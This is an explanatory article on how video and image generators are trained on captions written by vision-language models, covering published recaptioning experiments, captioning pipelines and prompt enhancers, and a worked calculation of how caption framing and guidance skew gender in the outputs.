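# Training video generators on captions written by vision-language models

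## Why generators are trained on machine-written captions

An image or video generator is a model that makes a picture or a clip from text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of pictures or clips, each paired with a text caption. For years the captions came from the web, where people had written them for other purposes. Today a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images or video as well as text and answers in text, usually writes them. A VLM that does this job is called a captioner, and replacing a training set's original text with the captioner's output is called recaptioning. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls recaptioned data standard for training image generators, and the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) also says the industry has settled on the practice.

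### How a generator learns from pairs

Most current generators are diffusion models. In training, the developers' code takes a picture, adds random noise to it, and has a neural network predict the clean original from the noisy version and the caption. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the paper on Google's generator Imagen, write the training objective as

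$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\;c)-x\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $x$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ the noise, and $c$ the caption in numerical form. The factors $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ fix how much picture and how much noise go into the mixture, and $w_t$ gives some noise levels more weight than others. Training pushes the squared error down over millions of pairs. To generate, the system starts from pure noise, removes a little of it in the direction the network predicts, and repeats until a picture emerges.

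In this kind of training, a caption affects the generator only through $c$. Sander Dieleman, who works on Google DeepMind's video model Veo, explains the effect in the talk *Building Image and Video Generators from Latents to Control* (AI Engineer, 2026). Noise destroys information, so many clean pictures could lie behind one noisy picture, and a network that must give a single answer gives their average, which is blurry. A caption that mentions a rabbit rules out most of these pictures, which makes the prediction sharper. The network therefore learns to use a word to the extent that the word helped it predict training pictures. If no caption ever mentions the tiles behind a bathtub, the network can still learn to draw tiles, but no wording will reliably change them. If captions often have nothing to do with their pictures, the network learns to give the text less weight.

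Developers partly compensate at generation time with guidance. The network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. This makes the pictures match the prompt better but vary less. Guidance can only amplify links between words and pictures that the network has already learned in training.

The text encoder is a language model that turns a caption or prompt into the list of vectors the network receives, written as $c$ in the formula. Imagen used T5-XXL, a model trained only on text, and kept its weights frozen so that the team could compute the vectors for the whole training set in advance. Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the encoder improved Imagen much more than enlarging the image network did. The main alternative was CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their texts. Human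 raters preferred the T5 version on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts. CLIP is also limited to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't process long captions in full. Many recent generators use large language models or VLMs as encoders, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the report on an open image generator from Princeton.

### What alt-text leaves out

Before recaptioning, captions were mostly alt-text, the text that web authors attach to an image in a page's code. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) cites web accessibility guidelines, under which alt-text should convey an image's purpose and need not describe it. A portrait's alt-text may name the sitter and the photographer but omit clothes, posture and background. Some alt-text also contains irrelevant text. The paper gives an example from LAION, the open web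 dataset behind Stable Diffusion, in which the alt-text for a motorcycle gives a model name and then continues "Black Bedroom Furniture Sets. Home Design Ideas".

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), the paper on OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3, reports that human-written web text typically omits secondary objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the position and number of things, their colours and sizes, and any writing visible in the picture. Users of early generators also found these details hard to control. The paper hypothesizes that generators ignored parts of a prompt because the text they were trained on described the pictures so poorly. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which introduced an open set of machine-written captions, likewise says that alt-texts "are not truly captions".

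### The DALL-E 3 procedure

OpenAI's remedy was to build a captioner and rewrite the text of the training set. The captioner is a language model with one extra input. An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it; a captioner predicts each token from the ones before it and from the image. Slightly simplified, training maximises

$$L(t,i)=\sum_j \log P\left(t_j \mid t_{j-k},\dots,t_{j-1};\,F(i);\,\Theta\right)$$

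where $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the text, $\Theta$ stands for the captioner's parameters, and $F(i)$ is a compressed summary of the image $i$ that CLIP supplies. The summary is there because a raw image has far too many pixel values to feed in directly.

Betker and colleagues first pretrained this model on their existing pairs of images and text. It captioned well but had the same faults as its training text, including a tendency to leave out details. So they made two fine-tuned versions of the pretrained model, continuing the training of each on a different small, deliberately chosen dataset. The first dataset held captions that described only the main subject, and the captioner trained on it writes what the paper calls short synthetic captions. The second held long captions that also covered surroundings, background, visible text, style and colouring. The captioner trained on it writes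 "descriptive synthetic captions", an early form of what the field now calls dense captions. The researchers then used both captioners to caption every image in the training set.

The paper prints the results for a photograph of a bathroom:

| Text | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Alt-text | "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" |
| Short synthetic caption | "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor" |
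| Descriptive synthetic caption | Five sentences. The first is "this luxurious bathroom features a modern freestanding bathtub in a crisp white finish"; the rest add a wooden accent wall with glass-like panels, three pendant lights above the tub, a large window and a potted plant. |

A generator would learn nothing about bathtubs from the alt-text. The long caption gives a number (three lights), a position (above the tub) and a good deal of background, which are the details the method was designed to recover. It also includes opinions about the room ("luxurious", "a serene and relaxing ambiance" and "a touch of sophistication"), and the generator trains on these along with the descriptions of the lights and the plant.

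### What the tests found

To measure the effect of captions, Betker and colleagues trained three identical diffusion models on the same images at a resolution of 256 pixels, changing only the text. Each model trained for 500,000 steps at a batch size of 2,048, or about a billion images counting repeats. The first model used only the original captions, the second used 95% short synthetic captions, and the third used 95% descriptive synthetic captions. The team then generated 50,000 images from each model and computed CLIP scores. A CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text, here multiplied by 100 and averaged over all the images.

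Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly better than the baseline against original captions and markedly better against descriptive synthetic ones. The authors conclude that synthetic captions have no downside, which is a strong conclusion to draw from CLIP scores alone. The second comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the same captioner wrote both the training and the test text. Saharia and colleagues had also noted that CLIP is ineffective at counting, and Oh and colleagues observe that its text encoder truncates long captions. The score may well not capture part of the improvement that dense captions were meant to bring.

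A further test compared models trained with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions. For each training example, a random draw picked the synthetic caption with that probability and the original caption otherwise. The team kept some human-written text because synthetic captions may contain patterns, hard to spot in advance, that the generator would otherwise learn. The 65% model scored so far below the others on every evaluation that they dropped it midway. Among the other three, scores always rose with the share of synthetic captions, though the plotted scores span less than a point. DALL-E 3 itself was trained on 95% synthetic and 5% original captions.

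On DrawBench, a vision-capable version of GPT-4 judged 70.4% of DALL-E 3's images correct, against 49.0% for DALL-E 2. But the paper warns in a footnote that this comparison does not measure the effect of synthetic captions, because DALL-E 3 has many other improvements that the team lacked the time and computing power to test separately. The evidence on captions comes from the controlled runs, which show a more modest improvement. The paper also traces DALL-E 3's trouble with object placement and species names to the same weaknesses in the captioner.

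Segalis and colleagues at Google Research developed a similar method, RECAP, and describe DALL-E 3 as concurrent work with very similar main ideas. Google's generator Parti had used machine-written captions for some of its training images before either, in 2022. The RECAP experiment is in some ways more informative than DALL-E 3's. The team asked human raters to caption just 100 images, once in a short sentence and once in one or two detailed sentences, limiting the length to fit CLIP's 77 tokens. They fine-tuned PaLI, an existing Google captioner, on these captions for 300 steps. They then used it to relabel 10 million LAION photographs and continued training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on them, with an even mix of short and long captions. As a control, they trained a second copy for the same number of steps on the same photographs with the original alt-text.

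Human raters then marked which images followed the prompt without serious deformities. On prompts from MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs with human-written captions, the success rate was 29.3% for the original Stable Diffusion, 33.4% for the alt-text control and 48.1% for RECAP. On DrawBench the figures were 15.6%, 13.2% and 22.1%. RECAP's improvement therefore came mostly from the new captions, since extra training on the same photographs with the old text did little or nothing.

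RECAP also suggests two separate reasons why machine-written captions help. They resemble what people type into a generator more closely than alt-text does, and longer captions carry more information about each picture, so the model can learn more from each example. Short captions mostly provide the first benefit, and long ones the second. Models trained only on short captions produced images whose overall statistics came closer to those of real MS-COCO photographs, but they were barely better at drawing the objects named in a prompt. Their score from an automatic object detector rose from 80.80 to 81.95, compared with 86.16 for models trained only on long captions.

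*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports the gain from machine-written captions separately for each skill. The model's developers trained two models for 250,000 steps, one on original captions and one on an even mix of original captions and captions from CogVLM, an off-the-shelf VLM. They tested both on GenEval, a benchmark that uses short prompts and checks the generated images for specific objects and their properties.

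| GenEval skill (success rate, %) | Original captions | 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 6.50 | 18.00 |
| Giving each object its own colour | 11.75 | 24.75 |
| Counting | 33.44 | 41.56 |
| Two objects | 41.41 | 52.53 |
| Colour of one object | 71.54 | 68.09 |
| Single object | 95.00 | 93.75 |
| Overall | 43.27 | 49.78 |

Most of the improvement is in areas where alt-text provides the least information. The score for the colour of a single object fell by three points, but this may be noise because there was only one training run per condition. The developers stopped at 50% machine-written captions because they worried that a generator might forget concepts the VLM had not learned. This was a judgement call, since the experiment compared no other ratio. Opinion has since shifted towards using more machine-written captions, and Zeng and colleagues trained i1 only on long ones. They also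 compared captions of the same images from five VLMs in Alibaba's Qwen family, and found that the choice of captioner substantially affected the generator.

### Why users' prompts then needed rewriting

A generator trained on dense captions works best with similarly detailed prompts, but people don't usually write prompts that way. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 rewrite users' short prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3, with instructions to make them "extremely detailed and descriptive" in 15 to 80 words. A language model used this way is called a prompt enhancer, and Betker and colleagues call the rewriting "upsampling".

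Lengthening prompts seems to have helped DALL-E 3 more than older generators. On lengthened DrawBench prompts, with the judge still checking images against the original wording, DALL-E 3's score rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. DALL-E 2's rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, and Stable Diffusion XL's from 46.9% to 51.1%. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Zeng and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, training otherwise identical generators on the same images with different shares of long captions. They then gave each model the GenEval prompts in several forms: as written, repeated twelve times, and rewritten by a small language model into a descriptive paragraph.

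| Long captions in training | Original short prompts | Prompts repeated 12 times | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repeating a prompt adds no information, yet it nearly triples the score of the generator trained only on long captions, as the middle column of scores shows. Much of that model's failure on short prompts must therefore come from their length rather than from missing information. Mixing some short captions into training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The best scores in the table belong to models that trained mostly or wholly on long captions and then received rewritten prompts, which supports combining long-caption training with prompt rewriting.

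Besides adjusting the prompt's length, the enhancer adds details the user didn't ask for. In one of the worked examples in OpenAI's instructions to GPT-4, the user requests a man holding a sword, and the sample answer describes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, with a blade that glows blue. A short prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, and the enhancer, a second language model, decides much of it before the generator starts work.

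### From still images to video

OpenAI later applied both steps to video with Sora, which it presented in February 2024. According to *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI trained a model to write highly descriptive captions, used it to caption every video in the training set, and had GPT turn users' short prompts into long ones. OpenAI reports that descriptive captions improved both how closely the videos matched the text and their overall quality, but it publishes no figures for either.

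All the controlled experiments above used still images. The main result probably carries over to video, because Sora learns by the same kind of denoising, trains on videos and images together, and treats an image as a single-frame video. The effects may differ in size, however, because a video caption must also describe movement, the order of events and camera work. Tests on still images cannot measure how well a captioner describes these or how much a generator gains from the descriptions.

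Later developers have kept pairing a captioner with an enhancer, in more elaborate forms. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a video generator whose training captions are long records in JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read. Its "Caption Rewriter" first uses a language model to expand the user's prompt into a compact description of the action, then puts that description into the format of the training captions. Little is known about how captions are written for the large commercial systems. Dieleman calls data curation essential to good results but says it is part of the "secret sauce" that he cannot discuss.

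VLMs now write most of the text from which generators learn to link words to what appears on screen. Developers adopted these captions because they made generators follow prompts better. But a VLM has its own way of describing things. It makes mistakes, has to choose how to describe the people on screen, and sometimes uses evaluative words such as "luxurious". How much of this does the generator learn, and could developers choose captions to shape the generator on purpose?

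## How training videos are captioned

A video caption has to cover movement, the order of events and camera work, as well as sound if the generator produces it. In a hypothetical clip, a woman in a yellow raincoat wheels a bicycle across a wet square, pigeons scatter in front of her, and at the end she waves towards a café, while the camera travels alongside her. A frame from the middle shows a woman, a bicycle and some birds in the air, but not whether the birds are landing or leaving, or that she is about to wave.

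Developers caption training videos in several steps, and each step determines part of what the captions say, even the steps that seem unrelated to text. The most complete public description is *VidaForge* (2026), by a group of Shanghai researchers. It describes an open pipeline that turns raw footage into a finished training set, and it includes every prompt. Large companies publish less, but enough to compare their methods with *VidaForge* at several points.

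### Cutting the footage and picking frames

Raw video usually contains many shots, so developers first use software such as PySceneDetect to cut it automatically wherever the picture changes abruptly. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Tencent cut more than 10 million hours of video into clips of 2 to 10 seconds, then used a model to remove clips that still contained a transition. After further filtering for picture quality and visual appeal, about 800 million clips remained.

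Ju, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted long, continuous clips for *MiraData*. They cut YouTube videos with a sensitive scene-change detector, then rejoined neighbouring pieces if either two VLMs or two image-comparison models agreed that they belonged together. From YouTube, they kept only clips longer than 40 seconds. Clips across the whole dataset average 72 seconds.

The position of the cut determines which events a caption can include. If the cut comes just before the woman waves, no caption will mention waving. Filtering also matters, because a rejected clip gets no caption. *Wan* (2025), the report on Alibaba's open video generator, describes excluding footage with too many subjects or no clear main one, such as crowded street scenes.

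The VLM then receives a selection of still frames from the clip, and the selections differ a great deal:

| Project | Frames given to the captioner |
|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | 8 per clip, or about one every nine seconds for a clip of average length |
| Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *xGen-VideoSyn-1* | 4 per clip, with clips averaging 6.9 seconds |
| *VidaForge* | 2 per second, shrunk to 256 pixels on the short side |
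| *Wan* | 3 per second, up to 129, with full detail for every fourth frame only |

Captions leave out anything that happens between two frames unless the captioner guesses it. Qin and colleagues, who built a generator at Salesforce, print a caption for a basketball clip in which a player shoots, two defenders try to block him, and "the outcome is not shown". The clip may have ended there, or the ball may have reached the basket between the third and fourth frames, but the generator trains on the same caption in either case.

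### Prompting or training the captioner

After choosing the frames, developers can steer the captioner through its prompt, its training, or both. Qin and colleagues relied on training. Their prompt is a stock preamble about a helpful assistant followed by "Please provide a description of this video." To set the style, they had a Mistral language model rephrase an existing collection of video captions to sound more like Sora's, then fine-tuned their captioner on the result. The captioner's output averages 84.4 words per video, and about 87% of its captions are between 50 and 120 words long.

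*VidaForge* used an off-the-shelf VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, with a long prompt specifying how to write the captions. The prompt tells the model to describe only observable evidence, keep events in order, treat the subject's motion and the camera's separately, and leave out "hidden intent, symbolism, or backstory". Readers can at least see from this prompt what the captions were meant to contain. With a one-line prompt, those decisions are spread across thousands of training examples, where they are much harder to find.

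The *Wan* team built a captioner by connecting an image encoder to a Qwen language model, and prepared training data for specific skills. For counting, it collected images whose web text contained a number and kept only those in which an object detector counted the same number of objects. For names, it gathered pictures of thousands of celebrities, landmarks and film characters, using a retrieval model that was good at recognising individuals, "particularly Chinese celebrities". A captioner trained this way will write some people's names, depending on whose pictures were collected, where another would write "a man in a suit". The team added the captions it rated highest, which were written by human annotators, in the last stage of training.

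### ShareGPT4Video and the order of events

Getting events in the right order was the hardest part for early captioners. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) published the best-known open solution in *ShareGPT4Video*. They wanted to use GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, which accepted images but not video. When they gave it all the frames of a clip at once with timestamps, it sometimes confused their order, and it did worse with more frames. When they pasted the frames into one large image, the captions lost detail.

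So they had GPT-4V describe one change at a time. First they took a frame every two seconds and dropped those that added little. If $e_t$ is the vector that CLIP (the picture-and-text matching model described earlier) assigns to frame $t$, and $k$ is the last frame kept, they kept frame $t$ only when

$$\mathrm{sim}(e_t, e_k) < \tau$$

that is, when its similarity to the last kept frame fell below a fixed threshold $\tau$. They always kept the first and last frames. This saves a lot of work on a static shot. It also means that a change too small to move CLIP's vector much, such as a slight shift of expression, may never reach the captioner.

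GPT-4V then wrote a full description of the first kept frame. For each later frame, it received the previous frame, the text it had written about that frame, and the new frame, and described what had changed in actions, objects, surroundings and camera. Finally, GPT-4 merged these notes into one caption. In the paper's main example, a man making a salad, this took 18 calls to GPT-4V and one to GPT-4. The researchers can also caption any part of a processed video by merging only the notes for that part. The design's weakness is that GPT-4 never sees the video, so if a note misses the moment when the man adds the garlic, GPT-4 cannot restore it.

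In this way the team captioned 40,000 videos of up to two minutes, about two thirds of them from the YouTube dataset Panda-70M. Around 70% of the captions are 200 to 400 words long. Paying for that many calls per video was impractical for millions of clips, so the team fine-tuned an open VLM on the 40,000 captions. They used the resulting captioner, ShareCaptioner-Video, on 4.8 million more clips from stock-footage sites, about 3,000 hours of video. Captioning these clips took roughly 4,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Ten volunteers compared the new captioner with GPT-4V on 100 videos. They preferred GPT-4V's caption 37.8% of the time and the new captioner's 36.5%, and judged most of the rest comparable.

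Smaller models are now commonly trained on a larger model's captions, and they may pick up other habits from it too. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4V to state facts without metaphor, personification, speculation or "waxing lyrical", and told GPT-4 to leave out "aesthetic rhetoric". Yet in the sample they printed, their smaller model, ShareCaptioner-Video, describes a hotel room with a view of the Eiffel Tower as "cozy", with a "serene ambiance" and "elegant décor", although one sample is weak evidence.

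By the paper's count, adjectives make up only 2.8% of the new captioner's words, compared with 11.2% of GPT-4V's. But the sample shows that instructions to the first model don't guarantee plain prose from the second. The team acknowledges that it did not check each caption for social bias.

Chen and colleagues tested the detailed captions by fine-tuning two copies of an open video generator on equal numbers of videos, one with the detailed captions and the other with one-sentence captions. The copy trained on detailed captions followed a long prompt about a fireworks display, and the other did not. Evidence from video is rare, but this comparison consists of a few example clips without scores, and a long prompt suits the copy trained on long captions.

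### Camera, style and mood

Camera movement is hard to identify from frames because a moving subject can change the picture in the same way as a moving or zooming camera. If the woman with the bicycle grows larger from one frame to the next, she may be coming closer or the camera may be zooming in. The *Wan* team found that even GPT-4o and Gemini Pro struggled with camera angles and motion, so it labelled a set of videos for both and trained its captioner on them.

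Tencent's earlier report, *HunyuanVideo* (2024), describes a separate classifier for 14 types of camera movement, including zooms, pans, static shots and handheld shots. The classifier's label is added to the caption only when its confidence is high, so messy or unusual camera work probably goes unlabelled more often. In *VidaForge*, a small Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, fills in a form about the camera and may answer "unknown". The captioner then turns the form into ordinary sentences and is instructed not to over-emphasise tiny shakes. The generator's training data will therefore still include slightly shaky footage, but few captions will mention the shake.

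Some developers remove descriptions of the camera from captions. *Hy-Nomas* (2026) describes a world model, a video generator that lets the user steer through the scene. Its captions put camera sentences between special tags so that, when the developers have an estimated camera path for a clip, they can delete those sentences and train on the path instead. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) likewise gives each video a caption designed to separate the scene from the motion. For first-person footage, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* uses the camera field to describe how the wearer's head and body move.

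To make sure that captions cover all these matters, many teams use a caption schema, a fixed list of parts that every caption must contain. The one from Ju and colleagues has six parts, and other researchers have reused it. An existing captioner writes the short caption, which GPT-4V receives as a hint together with eight frames arranged in a grid. GPT-4V then writes the other five parts in one reply. For the invented clip, the result might look like this:

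| Part | What it covers | Possible text |
|---|---|---|
| Short caption | Main subject and action | A woman walks a bicycle across a square. |
| Dense caption | Subject, movement, setting, style and camera together | A woman in a yellow raincoat wheels a bicycle across a wet cobbled square. Pigeons take off in front of her. She then raises her right hand and waves towards a café. The camera travels beside her. The footage is realistic, in muted colours. |
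| Main object | Its attributes, actions, position and movement | The woman has short dark hair and a knee-length yellow raincoat. She moves from left to right with both hands on the handlebars, then lets go with one hand to wave. |
| Background | Objects, place, weather and time | A cobbled square in daylight, shortly after rain, with pigeons on the ground and café tables behind. |
| Camera | Pans, zooms and other movements | The camera moves from left to right at walking pace and keeps the woman in the centre. |
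| Style | Artistic and photographic character | Realistic, with soft light and muted colours. |

Real captions in the dataset are longer, about 90 words for the dense caption and 214 for the last four parts together. Even this short version shows how a schema shapes the description. The schema requires a main object, so the pigeons end up in the background, although they move faster than anything else in the shot. The captioning model has to describe the style even if nothing about it stands out, and the schema has no part for sound.

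The seven-part schema in *HunyuanVideo* also includes atmosphere, with "cozy, tense, or mysterious" as examples. A captioner following it has to give the wet square a mood, and could justify either "melancholy" or "peaceful". The schema therefore requires for every clip the kind of word, like "luxurious", that appeared in the DALL-E 3 bathroom caption, which was meant as a description. *Beyond the Golden Data* (2026), a study of video training, uses captions from Gemini 2.5 Pro with eight parts, including the subject's appearance and attire, the aesthetic style, and technical ratings such as low, medium or high saturation.

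Ju and colleagues tested how the extra text affects generation. They prompted their video generator with short, dense and structured versions of captions from 50 videos. A measure of how far points in the picture move rose from 27.0 with short prompts to 52.5 with dense ones and 68.9 with structured ones, while visual quality barely changed. Because the test compared prompts given to one trained generator, it doesn't show which captions developers should train on.

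### Checking the caption and writing several lengths

Longer captions can include more detail, but they also give the captioning model more chances to make false statements. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* describes this trade-off. Tencent trained its captioner with reinforcement learning meant to reduce false statements while keeping the detail.

Another approach is to check each caption against the clip. Thoker, Vandeghen and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions*, gave a second VLM both the video and the caption and told it to remove anything the video didn't support. They did this for about 10 million videos to train video search models, but the same step would work for a generator's data. Their checker removes invented actions, subtitles, watermarks and inferences about speech, intentions or emotions. For the woman in the square, "waves"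 would stay and "happily greets a friend" would probably go. This makes captions more reliable, but it also removes words that people often use in prompts. The researchers note that some errors survive because the checker is also a fallible VLM.

Automatic format checks take less work but are much weaker. In *VidaForge*, only 49 of about 3.14 million clips failed at the captioning step. A caption passes if it has exactly the required text fields, even if it gets details wrong, such as the color of a woman's raincoat.

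Most pipelines then produce captions of several lengths, because users' prompts vary in length. *VidaForge* requests four versions at once, the shortest under 20 words and the longest between 100 and 200. The shortest contains only the main subject, the main action and the scene, and omits the camera and sound. Only the longest must describe lighting, colour and composition. To shorten captions, developers have to rank the details, and those they rank low are missing from the short captions of every clip.

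The *HunyuanVideo* team varies its captions by randomly dropping parts of the schema and recombining the rest. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), the report on a small video generator, describes training in which a clip comes with its long caption 50% of the time, a short one 30% of the time and a truncated one 20% of the time. The *Wan* team also varies tone, using formal, informal and poetic captions.

Sound is the least developed part of captioning. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4V to leave it out, since the model couldn't process the clips' audio, and named this as a limitation. The *VidaForge* prompt has an optional audio mode in which the longest caption must quote all clearly audible speech and the shorter ones summarise it. If someone speaks but the words are unclear, the captioner must write a fixed sentence saying so. The *VidaForge* team ran its own experiments without audio.

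### What current systems disclose

The table compares generators whose reports describe their captioning in some detail, along with the open research pipeline.

| Project | Captioner | Form of the caption | Source of camera descriptions | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HunyuanVideo* | In-house VLM | Seven parts, plus source and quality tags | Dense description, plus a classifier with 14 movement types | Parts dropped and recombined |
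| *Wan* | In-house, built on a Qwen language model | Final-stage captions give style, then a summary, then details | Captioner trained on labelled clips | Long, medium and short; several tones |
| *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* | Three in-house captioners, for images, video and animating a still image | Text at several levels, plus properties such as shot type, lighting and atmosphere | Separate recognition model | Several levels of detail |
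| *Motif-Video 2B* | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Camera, subjects, actions, setting, light and colour, visible text | The same VLM | Long, short and truncated |
| *VidaForge* | Qwen3.6-27B | Four separate texts | Gemma 4 E4B | Under 20 to 200 words |

The captioning sections of the Wan and HunyuanVideo reports don't give typical word counts or the share of original web text kept in training. OpenAI reported that share as 5% for DALL-E 3. In *Motif-Video 2B*, the proportions of machine-written captions add up to 100%, so the mix includes no web text.

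Developers disclose prompt enhancers more readily, perhaps because users of an open model need one. The *Wan* team uses Qwen2.5-Plus to rewrite prompts in the same order as the final-stage captions. In one example, the rewrite of a prompt about a motor-boat chasing dolphins adds a bright blue sky and a helmeted driver whose expression is "focused and excited". *CAPE-T2V* (Jia, Hua and Zhang, 2026) reports that the official enhancer for the later Wan2.2 is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and that the one for Lightricks's generator LTX-2.3 is Google's Gemma 3-12B-IT.

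There is less public information about commercial systems, as Dieleman's silence about Veo's data suggests. *VidaForge* found that technical reports on many leading video models include little or nothing about how developers prepared the training data. Outsiders can't reconstruct the training captions from the finished generator with any certainty.

A few model families recur among projects that name their captioner. GPT-4V wrote the detailed captions for both MiraData and ShareGPT4Video in 2024. Qwen models now write captions for *Motif-Video 2B*, *VidaForge* and the experiments of Jia and colleagues. Wan uses Qwen language models both in its captioner and to rewrite users' prompts. Other projects use Gemini and Gemma models in similar roles. These are mostly open projects, and closed companies may well use different methods. When many developers share a captioner, a peculiarity in how it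 describes people, places or camera work can enter the training data of many generators.

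## What a caption can and cannot change in a generator

Captions affect a generator only through which words accompany which clips, and in a simple case arithmetic can predict the effect. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 hospital clips, 500 showing a male doctor and 500 showing a female doctor. The captioner writes "a doctor" for 80% of the men and 40% of the women, and "a medical worker" for everyone else. Every caption is accurate, so a person checking them one at a time would find no mistakes. Choosing between accurate descriptions is known as framing, and here the captioner's choice depends partly on gender.

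### What an ideal generator learns

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of clip $x$ in the training data and $q(c\mid x)$ the probability that the captioner writes caption $c$ for it. The share of all captions that read $c$ is then $q(c)=\sum_x p(x)\,q(c\mid x)$. A network that had learned to denoise perfectly at every noise level would respond to $c$ by generating clip $x$ with probability

$$p(x\mid c)=\frac{p(x)\,q(c\mid x)}{q(c)}$$

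This is Bayes' rule. A phrase calls up a clip more often if the clip is common, or if the captioner tends to use that phrase for it. In the hospital example, counting is enough:

| Caption | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| "a medical worker" | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| All clips | 500 | 500 | 50% |

So "a doctor" yields men two times out of three, although the training set is balanced. The generator has not become more male overall, however. If prompts arrive in the same proportions as the captions, 60% of them read "a doctor" and 40% "a medical worker", and men make up 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 25% = 50% of the outputs. The same is true of any captioner, because the probabilities of all the captions it could write for one clip add up to 1:

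$$\sum_c q(c)\,p(x\mid c)=\sum_c p(x)\,q(c\mid x)=p(x)$$

Captions therefore change which pictures a phrase produces, but not the overall mix. Suppose the captioner wrote "a doctor" for every man and "a medical worker" for every woman. The generator would never show a woman for "a doctor" or a man for "a medical worker", but women would still make up 50% of the pictures overall. Captions also can't add missing material, since $p(x\mid c)$ is zero wherever $p(x)$ is zero. Real generators do combine familiar things in new ways, which the formula doesn't cover. The derivation is the same whether $x$ is a picture or a video clip.

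### Why the overall mix shifts in practice

The balance holds only if users' prompts follow the same proportions as the captions, and there is no reason they should. "A doctor" is more natural to type than "a medical worker". If 90% of users type "a doctor" and the rest type "a medical worker", 62.5% of the outputs show men, even though no clip or caption has changed.

Prompts also differ from captions in wording, even after a prompt enhancer has rewritten them to resemble captions. Jia and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning two copies each of the video generators Wan2.2 and LTX-2.3 on the same videos, with captions in the same six-part schema. One copy's captions came from the enhancer that would later rewrite users' prompts, and the other's came from a separately prompted model. For both generators, the first copy scored 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points higher on all three benchmarks. Two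 models following the same schema can still produce different details and phrasings, and this seems to slightly affect the generator's results.

Developers also discard clips because of their captions. Jia and colleagues, for example, kept only videos whose captions passed a consistency check. Suppose such a check rejects half of the clips captioned "a medical worker" because the phrase is vague. That leaves 450 men and 350 women, so the training set is 56% male and $p(x)$ itself has changed. Dropping clips that a captioner refuses to describe can shift the mix in the same way.

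Real networks don't learn the ideal distribution exactly, either. A text encoder gives similar phrases similar vectors, so a network may partly confuse "a doctor" with "a medical worker", which would pull the 67% back towards 50%. Errors can also increase the skew. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports that diffusion models amplified strong spurious correlations in their training images.

### How guidance sharpens associations

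The largest departure from the formula in everyday use probably comes from guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling. In idealised form, guidance with weight $w$ generates clips with probability proportional to

$$p(x)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{w}$$

The ratio in brackets measures how much more likely a clip becomes once the caption is known. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) describes it as an implicit classifier, meaning a score for how strongly a clip suggests the caption. A weight of 1 gives $p(x\mid c)$, and larger weights favour the clips that suggest the caption most strongly.

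The captioner uses "a doctor" twice as often for men as for women, so without guidance the odds that a generated doctor is a man are 2:1. With guidance at $w=3$, they rise to $2^3$:1, or 89% men. For "a medical worker", the same guidance lowers the odds of a man from 1:3 to 1:27.

| Guidance weight | Men for "a doctor" | Men for "a medical worker" | All outputs, 60% of prompts "a doctor" | All outputs, 90% of prompts "a doctor" |
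|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 3.6% | 54.8% | 80.4% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.05% | 59.6% | 89.3% |

Guidance changes the overall mix of men and women in the output even when prompts match the training captions in wording and frequency. At high guidance weights, nearly every "doctor" is a man and nearly every "medical worker" is a woman, so the share of men approaches the share of prompts that say "a doctor". Weights this high are normal. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

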